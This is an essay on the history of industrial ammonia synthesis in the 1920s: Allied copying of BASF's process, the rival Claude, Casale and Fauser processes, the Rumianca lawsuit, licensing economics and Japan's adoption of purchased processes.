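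Brunner Mond bought the site in April 1920 for Synthetic Ammonia and Nitrates, a company it was about to form. When an MP asked about the price in March 1925, the Secretary of State for War replied that disclosing the terms would be "contrary to the public interest" (Hansard, 1925). In another question, an MP alleged that a Colonel Pollitt had served on the Oppau commission while he was a director of the purchasing firm. The allegation shows how closely people at the time connected the visit with the sale.

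Brunner Mond had the government's report, its own investigators' observations and the catalyst samples. Former BASF employees reportedly helped it as well, though how much they contributed is uncertain. If they did, the company also had access to some experience that could not be obtained from the report or the samples.

Brunner Mond had made ammonia by 1920 in a pilot plant at Winnington in Cheshire, according to Grace's Guide's *ICI Billingham Division*. Billingham produced its first ammonia in December 1924, more than four years after the company bought the site. The pilot plant had shown that the company could carry out the reaction, but the company still had to build large gas generators, purification equipment and compressors, and get them to run together continuously. Some of the delay may have been commercial, because the wartime urgency had passed and the company was now risking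 its own money.

Of the three copies, Billingham was the closest to BASF's plants. It used water gas for hydrogen and even made ammonium sulphate in BASF's way. Most producers neutralized ammonia with sulphuric acid. BASF instead stirred powdered gypsum (calcium sulphate) into water and added ammonia and carbon dioxide:

CaSO₄ + 2NH₃ + CO₂ + H₂O → CaCO₃ + (NH₄)₂SO₄

This saved the cost of the acid, and the carbon dioxide was free because making hydrogen from water gas produces it as waste. The method left large amounts of chalk. In Germany most of it went onto the ground, where it formed lakes of sludge. The English company tried mixing chalk with ammonium nitrate to stop the nitrate from absorbing moisture, although BASF had reportedly tried this some years earlier with little success.

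By 1927 Billingham could fix 22,000 tons of nitrogen a year. Ernst reports that its owners, by then part of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), were adding 53,000 tons of capacity, due to be running by the start of 1928, and planned to add another 75,000 later. This would bring the total to 150,000 tons, more than the 125,000 that Oppau fixed in 1926-27. The first plant had taken nearly six years from the Oppau report. The company expected the next one, more than twice as large, about three years after the first started, and by then it had its own operators and record of faults to work from.

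### Were the processes stolen?

In his 1927 complaint about stolen patents and men in uniform, Nikodem Caro also said that most of the new factories were built out of "political necessity" rather than for economic reasons, according to *Non-BASF Ammonia Technologies*. He said governments wanted their own supplies of fertilizer and munitions. Caro had an interest in the matter, since ammonia synthesis was taking business from his own cyanamide process, but parts of his complaint were true.

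The catalyst at Syracuse supports Caro's case. General Chemical had spent years working on its own catalysts, but it also received details of BASF's from Oppau through Brunner Mond. The patents support his case less well. Ernst understood that every American company making synthetic ammonia held a licence under Haber's patents from the Chemical Foundation. Caro could fairly object that the law behind those licences served the country that passed it. But General Chemical had developed a similar process before the patents were confiscated and had found its own converter steel. Its plant also served private customers, mainly in refrigeration, so Caro's political explanation does not fit.

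The Washington laboratory came closest to ordinary theft, if its uniformed officers did take samples without permission. The army funded the work partly because it wanted munitions. The case did BASF little commercial harm, because the firms that received the process free made only a few tons of ammonia a day, for uses in which BASF had no large stake.

Billingham is Caro's strongest example. It began as a munitions project, and its buyer received an official report on a competitor's factory. It grew into a large fertilizer producer that used BASF's methods from the coke to the finished sulphate. BASF had not agreed to sell the information, so whether this was theft depends on whether the Allies were entitled to inspect German factories under the occupation and pass what they learned to private firms.

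Caro was less convincing when he implied that the stolen knowledge was enough to create an industry. General Chemical needed about six years to get from its first pilot plant to Syracuse, the Washington laboratory about five to produce a small unit, and Brunner Mond nearly six to get from the Oppau report to Billingham's first ammonia. BASF had taken four years to get from Haber's apparatus to Oppau. These periods include time spent waiting for money and customers, so they overstate the engineering work. But all three groups had seen or received the catalyst by 1919 or soon after, and they should have finished much sooner if the catalyst had been the main obstacle. The visits probably saved them some years of searching for a catalyst and much doubt about which methods would work on a large scale, but they still had to learn to build and run the plants.

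French troops controlled the Oppau site, but the French inventor Georges Claude, whom Caro exempted from his accusation, did not copy its process. Claude worked at about 1,000 atmospheres and passed the gas through several converters in a row instead of recirculating it.

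## Inventing around the patents: Claude, Casale and Fauser

Georges Claude filed his first patent on ammonia synthesis on 31 March 1917, about two years before he toured Oppau with an official French party. He was a founder and director of L'Air Liquide, a French company that separated gases by liquefying air, and he had already decided against BASF's design. *La nouvelle chimie de l'azote dans l'entre-deux-guerres* (Emptoz, 2014) relates that Claude wanted to challenge BASF's claim to a world monopoly and concluded that the company's process used too low a pressure. Within months, the Italian chemist Luigi Casale also chose a higher pressure. Another Italian, the engineer Giacomo Fauser, stayed near BASF's pressure but got his hydrogen in a different way.

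### Making BASF's knowledge unnecessary

Someone inventing around a rival's patents and secrets tries to do without the information a copyist would need. General Chemical and Brunner Mond wanted BASF's catalyst recipe because a plant running at 200 atmospheres needs a very active catalyst. A less active catalyst is enough at 800 atmospheres, so the recipe is much less useful at that pressure.

All three inventors built on earlier work. They all combined nitrogen and hydrogen over hot iron. Casale had studied under Walther Nernst in Berlin in 1912 and 1913, and Claude saw Oppau in 1919. Emptoz considers Casale's process broadly similar to BASF's, which is right about the chemistry. But BASF's hardest problems had been in the equipment, and the new designs differed so much in that respect that BASF's drawings would have been of limited use.

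BASF's patents were less of an obstacle to Claude and Casale than the lack of its secrets and know-how. American firms could already use the patents, and the peace treaty had made the French state the owner of Haber's patents in France. Claude and Casale still needed patents of their own, to have something to sell and some protection against each other. L'Air Liquide's *Postupak sintetične fabrikacije amonijaka, počevši od njegovih sastojaka* (1923), the Yugoslav edition of Claude's first ammonia patent, begins with earlier proposals, which had ranged from 1 to 100 atmospheres. Claude could present very high pressure as the new part of his process.

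### What higher pressure gains

In June 1920 Claude gave French chemists figures in support of his method. At 550 °C, the gas at equilibrium contained 6.7 percent ammonia at 100 atmospheres and 11.9 percent at 200. At 1,000 atmospheres and 536 °C it contained 40 percent. He said the share rose roughly in proportion to the pressure. His numbers only partly support this, since doubling the pressure from 100 to 200 atmospheres raised the share by 78 percent.

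The proportional rule works only while ammonia is a small part of the gas. As more of it forms, less nitrogen and hydrogen remain to react. Allowing for this, the equilibrium relation for one part nitrogen to three parts hydrogen becomes

x / (1 − x)² = 0.325 × √K × P

where x is the share of ammonia, P is the total pressure and K depends on temperature. Alfred Larson and Barnett Dodge, of the government laboratory in Washington, published measurements up to 100 atmospheres in 1923, and Larson extended them to 1,000 atmospheres the next year. The table compares their results at 500 °C with two predictions, both of which start from the measured value at 100 atmospheres.

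| Pressure, atmospheres | Ammonia if proportional to pressure | Ammonia from the relation above | Ammonia measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 300 | 32% | 23% | 26% |
| 600 | 64% | 34% | 42% |
| 1,000 | over 100% | 43% | 57% |

Simple proportion gives an impossible answer at 1,000 atmospheres. The fuller relation gives too low a figure because it treats the gas as ideal, when at such pressures the molecules are close enough to affect one another in a way that favours ammonia. Claude exaggerated the rule, but high pressure did offer a large gain.

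No working converter reaches equilibrium, because the gas does not stay on the catalyst long enough. Travis gives 5 to 8 percent ammonia for BASF's process and 15 to 18 percent for Casale's. The difference greatly affects how much gas a plant has to recirculate. From Ernst's gas densities, a ton of ammonia occupies about 45,000 cubic feet at 20 °C and ordinary pressure, and making it takes 90,000 cubic feet of synthesis gas. (His ton is 2,000 pounds.) If 6 percent of the gas leaving the converter is ammonia, and the plant removes all of it, the gas that has to go round again for each ton is

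45,000 × 94/6 = 705,000 cubic feet

At 17 percent it is

45,000 × 83/17 ≈ 220,000 cubic feet

The first plant recirculates nearly eight times as much gas as it takes in fresh, and the second about two and a half times as much. The second plant also compresses its gas more, so its pipes and vessels can be much smaller for the same output.

The work needed to compress the fresh gas grows with the logarithm of the pressure. For an ideal gas, ln 850 / ln 200 is about 1.27, so compression to 850 atmospheres takes about 27 percent more work than compression to 200. Real gases need somewhat more. This helps explain why Travis finds that the Claude and Casale processes did not use much more energy than processes at far lower pressures.

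High pressure also makes the ammonia easier to collect. According to figures in Ernst, gas cooled to 15 °C at 300 atmospheres still contains about 5½ percent ammonia vapour. At 200 atmospheres it contains more. BASF's gas started with only 5 to 8 percent ammonia, so water cooling would have condensed little of it, and the company had to dissolve the ammonia in water or use refrigeration. At Casale's pressure the gas left the converter with much more ammonia and could hold less of it when cold, so most of the ammonia condensed with ordinary cooling water.

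The main drawbacks of higher pressure are stress and heat. For a given steel, a vessel that must hold five times the pressure needs a much thicker wall or a narrower bore. The reaction also releases about 12,000 calories per mole of ammonia, and warming the gas by 1 °C takes roughly 8 calories per mole. Each additional percentage point of ammonia therefore heats the gas by about 15 °C if no heat escapes, which means a rise of 90 °C at 6 percent ammonia and around 255 °C at 17 percent. BASF's high-pressure rivals therefore had to keep their converters from overheating, whereas BASF had worried about keeping its early ones hot enough.

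### Claude's converters in series

Claude was unusually well equipped for the work, because L'Air Liquide could supply nitrogen from liquid air and its factory at Montereau, south-east of Paris, already made hydrogen for military balloons. He compressed the gas in two stages, first to 200 atmospheres and then to about 1,000.

Claude spent less effort on the catalyst than BASF had. He wrote that uranium, osmium, molybdenum or iron oxide would all work, provided the material was not pure. In practice he used iron oxide, which the hydrogen reduced to iron inside the converter. Another French group, under the chemist Marcel Guichard, began a systematic search for catalysts in March 1917 and tested 400 substances.

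Claude's converters were small tubes grouped in batteries of four to eight. A narrow tube can hold a given pressure with a thinner wall than a wide one and is easier to cool. Heat exchangers transferred heat from the tubes to the incoming gas. Claude needed steel that could withstand the conditions, so he turned to two well-known metallurgists, Pierre Chevenard and Charles-Édouard Guillaume, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1920. Chevenard's company supplied nickel-chromium alloys.

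The gas passed through several converters in turn, and the plant removed the ammonia after each one. Claude therefore needed no pump to send unused gas back to the start. Emptoz reports a yield of 23 percent in 1918. If this was the share of ammonia in the gas leaving a converter, then the fraction of the incoming gas that had reacted was

2 × 0.23 / (1 + 0.23) ≈ 0.37

The factor of 2 appears because two volumes of synthesis gas make one volume of ammonia. Each converter would then pass on 63 percent of the gas it received. Four in series would leave 0.63⁴, or about 15 percent, so the plant would use about 85 percent of its gas in a single pass. With 8 percent ammonia from each converter, as at Oppau, four converters would use only 47 percent, and reaching 85 percent would take twelve. Claude could do without recirculation because his pressure was so high.

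The arrangement also kept argon and methane from building up, as they can in a loop, because both gases left at the far end with the remaining hydrogen.

Francisci and Travis report that on 2 February 1920 Claude showed the French Academy of Sciences a unit that made 6 to 7 litres of liquid ammonia an hour. At a little over 0.6 kg per litre, this was about 100 kg a day if the unit ran without stopping. By 26 November, with a different arrangement of tubes, he had reached 60 to 70 litres an hour, or about a ton a day. L'Air Liquide's *Usavršavanje postupka za direktnu sintezu amonijaka natpritiskom* (1923) covers an improvement that the company had first patented in France on 20 November 1920, so Claude was still altering the design as he enlarged it. On 21 April 1921 a plant for 5 tons a day was under construction. Emptoz puts Montereau's first production in 1922, at about 1,200 tons of ammonia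 a year, or 3.3 tons a day, which is two-thirds of what a 5-ton plant would make if it never stopped.

Claude also lacked a large supply of hydrogen. The electrolytic cells at Montereau made enough for trials but not for a factory, and there were no coke ovens nearby to supply more. He therefore cooled water gas until most of the carbon monoxide liquefied, drew off the hydrogen, and burned the carbon monoxide to drive the machinery. BASF had reacted the carbon monoxide with steam to make more hydrogen. By Ernst's figures, that method gives about 90 volumes of hydrogen from 100 of water gas, whereas Claude could recover at most the 50 already there. As a result, he needed much more coke for each ton of ammonia.

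Coke-oven gas suited him better because it was already about half hydrogen and L'Air Liquide knew how to separate gases by cooling. Claude's team had the method working at a coal mine in Béthune, in northern France, by the end of 1921. *An Improved Process for Combining the Production of Synthetic Ammonia* (*Building Progress*, 1921) describes the company's scheme, which starts with 250 to 300 cubic metres of gas per ton of coal, half of it hydrogen. With Ernst's allowance for losses, that would make about 55 to 65 kg of ammonia. Coke ovens already recovered some ammonia directly from the coal, but it contained only 4 to 5 pounds of nitrogen per ton of coal. Synthesis could therefore yield about twenty times as much nitrogen per ton if the plant captured all the hydrogen.

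Claude also looked for a fertilizer that could be made without sulphuric acid. He adapted the Solvay process, which makes soda from salt and leaves ammonium chloride in solution. He cooled the solution by evaporating liquid ammonia until the chloride crystallized. With potassium-bearing salt from the Alsace mines, which had become French in 1918, the process could yield a fertilizer that supplied both nitrogen and potassium.

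Accounts differ on how well the converters lasted. Emptoz says that Chevenard's alloys were a success, while Francisci and Travis say that the outer walls fractured and the process ran into operating difficulties. Both accounts may be biased, since Emptoz draws heavily on articles in which Claude was promoting his invention, and Francisci and Travis had help from the company that Casale founded. The alloys probably lasted long enough for demonstrations and small plants, but not as long as a factory owner would want. Trouble was likely because the design exposed hot steel to hydrogen at four or five times the pressure used at Oppau.

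### Casale's cooled shell

Casale turned to ammonia after a mercury compound poisoned him in 1917 during research on war gases in Naples. The poisoning forced him to give up that work and led to his death ten years later. He moved to Idros, a company in the central Italian city of Terni that made hydrogen for navy airships. By July 1917, he and two associates had applied for an Italian patent on a process that recirculated unused gas over a catalyst at 350 to 600 °C. The patent left out the pressure, presumably to make imitation harder. According to later accounts, he used an old gun barrel from the battleship *Dante Alighieri* as a converter. The apparatus made a few kilograms of ammonia.

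Idros needed its hydrogen for the military, so in July 1918 Casale made an arrangement with Rumianca, a chemical company in Piedmont, north-west Italy. Rumianca had idle compressors, and its soda works produced spare hydrogen. By May 1919 he had a unit there that could make 100 kg of ammonia a day, though it often stopped. The *Ammonia Book* places this pilot plant at Idros, but Francisci and Travis place it at Rumianca. Their version is more reliable because they work from the contracts and court papers.

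The Rumianca converter cracked when the temperature exceeded 400 °C, because hydrogen attacked the steel. Bosch had dealt with this problem by letting the hydrogen escape through holes in an outer jacket, and Claude by ordering better alloys. Casale instead kept the outer wall too cool for the hydrogen to damage it. In the converter he patented at Terni in September 1920, the cold gas entered at the bottom and flowed up along the inside of the shell. At the top it turned and flowed down next to the catalyst tube, which warmed it, then turned again and passed through the catalyst, which had an electric heater running down the middle. The outer shell never got hotter than 200 °C, so ordinary steel was strong enough. The American government's engineers used the same principle in their small converters.

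The rest of the plant was simpler than BASF's. At 800 to 850 atmospheres it needed about one-seventh as much catalyst, which could also be less active. Water cooling produced liquid, water-free ammonia, which BASF could get only with expensive refrigeration. Casale controlled the heat by leaving some ammonia in the gas that went back to the converter, which slowed the reaction. Water cooling left a little ammonia in the gas, so the cheaper condenser also helped keep the catalyst from overheating.

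Francisci and Travis write that Casale's yield was higher than theory predicted. They cannot mean the equilibrium yield at 500 °C, because at his pressure that would be roughly 50 percent ammonia, about three times what he got. His advantage was that he could stop the reaction far short of equilibrium and still make two or three times as much ammonia per pass as BASF.

His last major change was the ejector, which he invented in 1923 and introduced in 1927. An ejector is a nozzle in which a fast jet of gas drags a slower stream along with it. It replaced several of the circulation system's moving parts, which are hard to seal and lubricate at 800 atmospheres.

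### Rumianca, Carburo and the two lost years

On 17 May 1919 Casale and Rumianca signed a five-year contract. Rumianca would provide 3,000 cubic metres of hydrogen a day and equipment for making 1,070 kg of ammonia from it. Casale would receive 0.1 lire for each kilogram and could show the plant to outside investors. The agreement would lapse if Rumianca had not provided the equipment and hydrogen by 30 September.

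One of those investors was René Leprestre, the Franco-American president of Idros, who brought a group of Americans to see the plant in July. They heard that it had averaged 1,070 kg a day for three months, which was untrue. On 2 August Casale and Leprestre signed a secret contract for the patents. Leprestre would pay 500,000 lire, but only after Casale had revealed the catalyst recipe in front of two chemists, who would then watch the catalyst at work in the converter. The Americans would put 10 million lire into Rumianca, four times its share capital, to build a plant for 20 tons a day.

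Rumianca's chief executive, Alfonso Vitale, probably found out that same month. He began to obstruct the work and asked for changes to the contract, arguing that Casale had not yet shown that the process could work on an industrial scale. The deadline passed, Casale left for Terni, and Rumianca sued him.

Casale began building a unit at Terni in November 1919, was making about 200 kg of ammonia a day by April 1920 and finished the unit in June. Leprestre then paid for work on a larger plant, which would use 3,000 cubic metres of hydrogen a day. This time the hydrogen had to come from electrolysis. American plants needed about 12,300 kilowatt-hours per ton of ammonia. At that rate, making a ton a day would take about 500 kilowatts continuously.

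The town's electricity company could not sell Idros this power because it had agreed in 1910 not to supply any chemical firm that competed with Carburo, the local maker of calcium carbide and cyanamide. Carburo enforced the agreement, probably after a warning from Rumianca's vice-president. But Carburo's cyanamide patents were about to expire, and ammonia offered a cheaper way to make ammonium sulphate. In January 1921 Carburo agreed to inspect Casale's unit. Once satisfied, it took the Italian rights, and in April it and Idros formed the Società Italiana per l'Ammoniaca Sintetica (SIAS).

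Progress was faster after that. Casale had a 2-ton-a-day converter at Terni in September 1922, a 7.5-ton one in 1923 and 20-ton ones within about three years more. SIAS developed the larger converters at Nera Montoro, a disused electrochemical works nearby. Francisci and Travis equate 7.5 tons a day with 24,000 tons of nitrogen a year, but this cannot be right for one converter:

7.5 × 365 × 0.82 ≈ 2,250 tons of nitrogen

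It would take about eleven such converters to reach 24,000, so they have probably added a zero to 2,400. They are also wrong that Nera Montoro was the world's largest synthetic ammonia plant when SIAS built it in 1923, since Leuna and Oppau were far larger.

Meanwhile, the courts had found for Casale in December 1922 and again on appeal in July 1923. The remaining dispute was over how much the delay had harmed him. The chemist Giuseppe Bruni, who had inspected the plant for the American investors, argued on Casale's behalf that Rumianca had set him back two years and so deprived him of his advantage over Claude and Fauser. Rumianca replied that Casale could easily have rebuilt the plant at Terni and that his 1920 patent predated his rivals'. The second point was wrong about Claude, who had filed in March 1917.

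A panel of experts largely accepted Bruni's argument. It found that the converter on order for Rumianca could have been running by the end of October 1919, and the full one-ton plant by November 1920. In April 1929, with Casale two years dead, the court ordered Rumianca to pay him 2 million lire, and the total came to about 2.5 million. (Francisci and Travis convert this to more than 2.5 billion euros in today's money, but the exact figure they give is 2.6 million.)

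The experts' dates suggest a delay of less than two years. Casale finished his unit at Terni in June 1920, eight months after the converter could have started at Rumianca. The new company, which was to produce a ton a day, was formed in mid-1921, about eight months after the experts' date for the larger plant. The delay reaches two years only if one counts to the 2-ton converter of September 1922, which was a bigger machine. Rumianca also had a point about the technology, since the unit kept stopping in May 1919 and the converter that solved the cracking problem came only after Casale had left. Francisci and Travis add that neither Claude nor Fauser was competing with Casale outside Italy at that time, which nobody mentioned in court.

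Casale was nevertheless ahead at first. He had reached 100 kg a day in May 1919, and Claude reached about the same output nine months later, in February 1920. By the end of 1920 Claude was making a ton a day, while Casale was still trying to get electricity. Casale had lost his lead because of a local power contract and a quarrel between business partners.

Claude and Casale each took about five years to get from a first patent to a plant making two tons or more a day. The copyists in Washington and at Billingham had taken five to six. The comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that access to BASF's design made the work much faster. The high-pressure inventors avoided some of BASF's problems but had to solve others that BASF had never faced.

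### Fauser's electrolytic hydrogen

Fauser, an engineer at Novara in Piedmont, began by using electrolysis to make oxygen for welding, and he wanted a use for the by-product hydrogen. He made ammonia at about 200 to 300 atmospheres, close to BASF's pressure, and recirculated the gas as BASF did. In these respects his process looks more like a copy of BASF's than Claude's or Casale's does.

Fauser's process differed mainly in how it obtained hydrogen. Much of the Oppau plant existed to remove the carbon monoxide and sulphur that came with hydrogen made from coke. Electrolytic hydrogen contains neither, so Fauser avoided the purification stages, which were among the parts of the Haber-Bosch process that depended most on experience.

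Italy had good reason to prefer this method. It had little coal but plenty of water power in the Alps and the Apennines, and importing coke to make hydrogen would have made it dependent on foreign supplies again. Italian farmers used fertilizer containing about 17,500 tons of nitrogen in 1913, roughly a third of what the country's arable land needed by one estimate of the time. But the method took 15,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity per ton of nitrogen, so a works fixing 10,000 tons a year needed about 17,000 kilowatts around the clock. Few places could spare that much power, and Ernst estimated that electrolytic hydrogen accounted for only 15 percent of all synthetic ammonia in the late 1920s.

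In April 1921 Fauser was still looking for backers. He found one in Montecatini, a large Italian mining and fertilizer company. Its head, Guido Donegani, was also an adviser to Carburo, so he knew Casale's process well when he chose Fauser's. The court's experts thought that Casale's lawsuit may have put him off that process, as may the risk that Claude would claim priority over very high pressures. If so, Casale had got around BASF's patents but then run into another inventor's. Emptoz writes in a note that Montecatini supported Casale's early work, but in the Italian records his backers were Idros, Rumianca and Carburo.

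Montecatini first used Fauser's process on a small scale at Novara and then, in the mid-1920s, at a much larger works near Merano, in the Alps. Until about then it kept the process to itself, while Casale was already selling his abroad.

### Mont Cenis and Nitrogen Engineering

Lowering the temperature also increases the yield of ammonia, and can do so more than raising the pressure. According to Ernst, ammonia makes up about 10 percent of the gas at equilibrium at 200 atmospheres and 600 °C. Raising the pressure to 900 atmospheres increases its share to 30 percent, but cooling the gas to 400 °C at the original pressure increases it to nearly 40. Ernst therefore expected the greatest improvement to come from catalysts that worked at lower temperatures. But he noted that making more ammonia releases more heat, which the converter has to shed to stay cool. One remedy was to reduce the pressure.

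The Mont Cenis process followed this approach. The engineer Friedrich Uhde developed it for the Mont Cenis coal-mining company at Sodingen, in the Ruhr, where production began in 1928. It worked at about 100 atmospheres and a little over 400 °C, with a catalyst made from an iron-cyanide compound and hydrogen from coke-oven gas. At that pressure and 400 °C, ammonia makes up about a quarter of the gas at equilibrium, so a plant could fall well short of equilibrium and still match BASF's yield. The vessels did not have to be as strong, but they had to be larger for the same output, and impurities easily damaged the catalyst.

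Mont Cenis is a stricter test than Claude or Casale of whether BASF's patents could be invented around. Its owners were in Germany, where no government had confiscated the patents and BASF could defend them in court, so they could not rely on a Chemical Foundation or a peace treaty. But they had German engineers and equipment makers with high-pressure experience close at hand, which gave them an advantage over foreigners.

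The Nitrogen Engineering Corporation, an American firm, made fewer changes to BASF's approach. It recirculated the gas at roughly 200 to 300 atmospheres over an iron catalyst, and by the end of the 1920s two plants near Lille in northern France used its process. By then, American engineers had solved several problems that had troubled earlier builders. Ernst describes a plant at 300 atmospheres in which the fresh gas first passed through a purifier containing a catalyst that made little ammonia but was hard to poison. This ammonia condensed and carried off any water, leaving the gas clean and dry for the main converter. Liquid ammonia also lubricated the circulating pump, so no oil could reach the catalyst. The gas leaving the converter contained 20 percent ammonia at 475 °C, more than Casale obtained at nearly three times the pressure.

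The comparison shows that the yield depended on more than pressure. The catalyst, the temperature and the gas flow rate also affected it, and operators often accepted a lower yield to make more ammonia per hour. The yields in the table for Fauser, Mont Cenis and Nitrogen Engineering are therefore approximate.

| Process | Pressure, atmospheres | Ammonia in gas leaving converter | Main source of hydrogen | First industrial plant | Main weakness |
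|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 1,000 | 23% in 1918 trials | Water gas, then coke-oven gas | Montereau, 1922 | Hot converter walls that cracked |
| Casale | 800 to 850 | 15 to 18% | Electrolysis at Terni | Terni, 2-ton converter, 1922 | Compressors and seals for very high pressure |
| Fauser | 200 to 300 | Roughly 12 to 20% | Electrolysis | Novara, early 1920s; Merano, mid-1920s | Very large demand for electricity |
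| Mont Cenis | About 100 | Roughly 10 to 20% | Coke-oven gas | Sodingen, 1928 | Easily poisoned catalyst and large vessels |
| Nitrogen Engineering | 200 to 300 | About 20% | Depended on the site | Late 1920s | Still needed refrigeration and very pure gas |

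## Licensing: BASF's refusal and its rivals' sales

Firms that could neither copy BASF's process nor invent their own could try to buy one. BASF would not sell on terms that private firms would accept, but Luigi Casale sold his process on such terms from 1921, and by the end of the decade several competitors were selling theirs. Much of Japan's ammonia industry used purchased processes, as did Du Pont, one of the two large American producers.

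### What a buyer received

In law, a patent licence is little more than the owner's promise not to sue. American firms had nearly the same protection for using BASF's patents from October 1917, but it was not enough for them to work the process. The process licences sold in the 1920s were worth more because the seller also supplied what the patents left out.

Casale was a contractor as well as a licensor. According to Travis, he supplied customers with Italian-made converters, compressors and related equipment. The compressors came from Pignone of Florence, which in 1922 introduced the first commercial multistage machine suited to the pressures his process required. Buyers also got the catalyst, and Casale's 1919 contract with his backer René Leprestre provided for a laboratory at Terni that would give them the recipe. Casale also provided staff, at least to the American plant, where an Italian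 representative was present in July 1924 when a customer's chemist came to find out why the ammonia was impure.

The promise not to sue let the buyer use the patents, the recipe disclosed the main secret, and the equipment and visiting staff supplied much of the know-how. A buyer who received a finished converter still had to learn how to run it, but did not have to find out which steels crack in hot hydrogen.

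A licensor paid by the ton also has a reason to explain its process well, because it earns nothing until the customer's plant works. An upfront payment gives a weaker incentive, though a satisfied customer may order more equipment and impress other buyers. In a patent, by contrast, an inventor wants to claim as much and reveal as little as possible, as BASF did with its catalysts.

### BASF's terms

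Accounts differ on whether BASF refused outright. Travis writes that after the war it was not prepared to license the process. Francisci and Travis write in one place that it refused and in another that its conditions were too onerous for anyone to accept. Khosla (2004), in *Trade and Industrial Organization*, a study of the Japanese fertilizer market, gives the high cost of a licence as one reason Japanese firms did not use the process. BASF probably discussed terms but asked for so much that the effect was the same as a refusal. The main exception was its agreement with the French state, whose troops were occupying Oppau.

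Travis gives two reasons for BASF's refusal to license the process. BASF hoped to control the world market in nitrogen fertilizer, and any plant it licensed would compete with its own. It also wanted to use the process as a bargaining tool to enter international alliances that it could not have bought its way into.

BASF's talks with Du Pont about opening a Haber-Bosch plant in the United States fit the second aim, since they show that BASF was willing to see its process used abroad if it had a part in the business. The talks alarmed General Chemical and Solvay Process, which had hoped for a similar venture with BASF. Travis sees their concern as one reason for the merger that created Allied Chemical in 1920. The talks with Du Pont failed, and for a while Du Pont lost interest in ammonia. By the mid-1930s Allied Chemical made 60 percent of American synthetic ammonia and Du Pont 40 percent,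 both without BASF as a partner.

Claude and Casale had both filed patents in 1917, before BASF had any Allied customers to turn away, so Travis's claim that BASF's ambitions "spawned imitators" is only partly right. BASF's refusal did more to bring buyers to the rival processes than to inspire their invention.

### When refusal stops paying

Whether a producer gains by refusing a licence depends on what the buyer can do instead. The economists Ashish Arora, Andrea Fosfuri and Alfonso Gambardella discuss this in *Markets for Technology* (2001), where they weigh the income from a licence against the profit that the licensor loses to the new competitor. A simple version of the argument needs four quantities:

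- F, the fee the buyer would pay
- c, the licensor's cost of passing on the process
- D, the profit the licensor loses if the buyer's plant opens
- q, the chance that the buyer will get a working process elsewhere if the licensor refuses

If the producer sells, it gains F − c − D. If it refuses, it loses D anyway whenever the buyer succeeds elsewhere, which makes an average loss of q × D. Selling is therefore better when

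F − c > (1 − q) × D

Suppose, using invented figures, that the fee is 6 million marks, passing on the process costs the licensor 1 million, and the new plant would cost it 10 million in lost profit. If the buyer has no other source, q is 0 and the licensor should refuse, since the 5 million it would net is less than the 10 million it would lose. If the buyer has a better than even chance of finding another process, the licensor should sell. If the buyer is certain to find one, refusing would not prevent the lost profit, so the licensor should accept any fee above 1 million.

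For an inventor who owns no plants, D is close to zero, so selling is profitable whenever the fee covers the cost, whatever anyone else does. Casale was in this position outside Italy. He had no exports to protect, and Ammonia Casale, the company he and Leprestre founded in Lugano in April 1921, existed to exploit his patents abroad. If its process works, one such seller can make a large producer's refusal to license pointless.

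In 1919 BASF had good reason to think q was low. The American unit at Sheffield had failed, and Casale's best unit made 100 kg of ammonia a day with frequent stops. Refusing to license was therefore defensible, but it became less so as Casale's process improved. Japan was the first country outside Europe where BASF lost by refusing.

### Japan

The Japanese government seized BASF's ammonia patents as enemy property in 1917. Several chemical companies then set up a joint firm, Toyo Chisso, to make ammonium sulphate with the Haber-Bosch process. As in the United States, the seized patents did not lead to a working plant, and Toyo Chisso lasted until 1947 without making any ammonium sulphate. Instead it sold German ammonium sulphate, which allowed its owners to limit how much reached the Japanese market. Because it held the patent rights in Japan, it also collected royalties on the sulphate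 that Germany sent there.

The first firm to make synthetic ammonia in Japan was Nitchitsu, owned by Shitagau Noguchi, an engineer who had been making cyanamide on the southern island of Kyushu. Nitchitsu adopted the cyanamide process in 1908 and by 1912 was producing about 7,000 tons of ammonium sulphate a year. Enrico Cairo of Carburo, the Terni carbide company, introduced Noguchi to Casale. In December 1921 Noguchi agreed to pay Ammonia Casale 10 million lire.

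This was a lot of money for an unproven process, as Casale had not yet built even his 2-ton converter. It was twenty times what Leprestre had promised him in 1919, and twice the 5 million lire that Carburo and Idros allowed for the patents when they set up their joint company, even though those rights covered Italy, Romania and the countries of the former Austro-Hungarian Empire.

Khosla dates Noguchi's plant to 1924. But according to minutes from November 1923, the directors of Casale's American company heard that the plant was two months old and doing so well that Noguchi had ordered two more converters, each for 7.5 tons of ammonia a day. That means the plant started in about September 1923, about 21 months after the contract. The speaker had an interest in good news, but minutes written at the time are better evidence for the date than a general history of the industry. The large Casale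 works at Nera Montoro in Italy did not begin making ammonia until 1925, so Noguchi was using the process industrially before the inventor's partners had their main plant in production.

If they ran for 350 days a year, the two extra converters alone would make 5,250 tons of ammonia. That was enough for about 20,000 tons of ammonium sulphate, a third of Japan's average annual output of 60,000 tons from 1915 to 1921.

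Brunner Mond had taken nearly six years to get from the Oppau report to Billingham's first ammonia. This comparison somewhat overstates the time saved by licensing, because Billingham had to make hydrogen from coke and clean it, while Noguchi's company already knew how to run electrochemical works. Casale had also spent four years on the process before Noguchi paid for it, but buying the licence spared Noguchi most of that work.

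Ammonia Casale usually sold one licence for each country or region. If Noguchi's followed this pattern, other Japanese firms could not buy the same process and had to go to another seller. According to Khosla, they did so in the late 1920s and early 1930s. The Mitsui group adopted Claude's process, using hydrogen from coke-oven gas, and used a version modified by Du Pont for a second plant. The Sumitomo group chose the process of the American Nitrogen Engineering Corporation. Meanwhile, the state's chemical research institute in Tokyo had developed its own ammonia catalyst. Kobayashi and Kameyama use it as an example of original research in a national laboratory in *明治・大正時代のイノベーション*, a study of innovation in the Meiji and Taisho periods.

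The output figures suggest that having several sellers mattered more than Noguchi's early start. Khosla gives these yearly averages for ammonium sulphate:

| Period | Japanese output of ammonium sulphate, tons a year | As nitrogen (N), tons a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1912–14 | 10,000 | 2,100 |
| 1915–21 | 60,000 | 12,600 |
| 1927–32 | 294,000 | 62,000 |
| 1933–39 | 787,000 | 165,000 |

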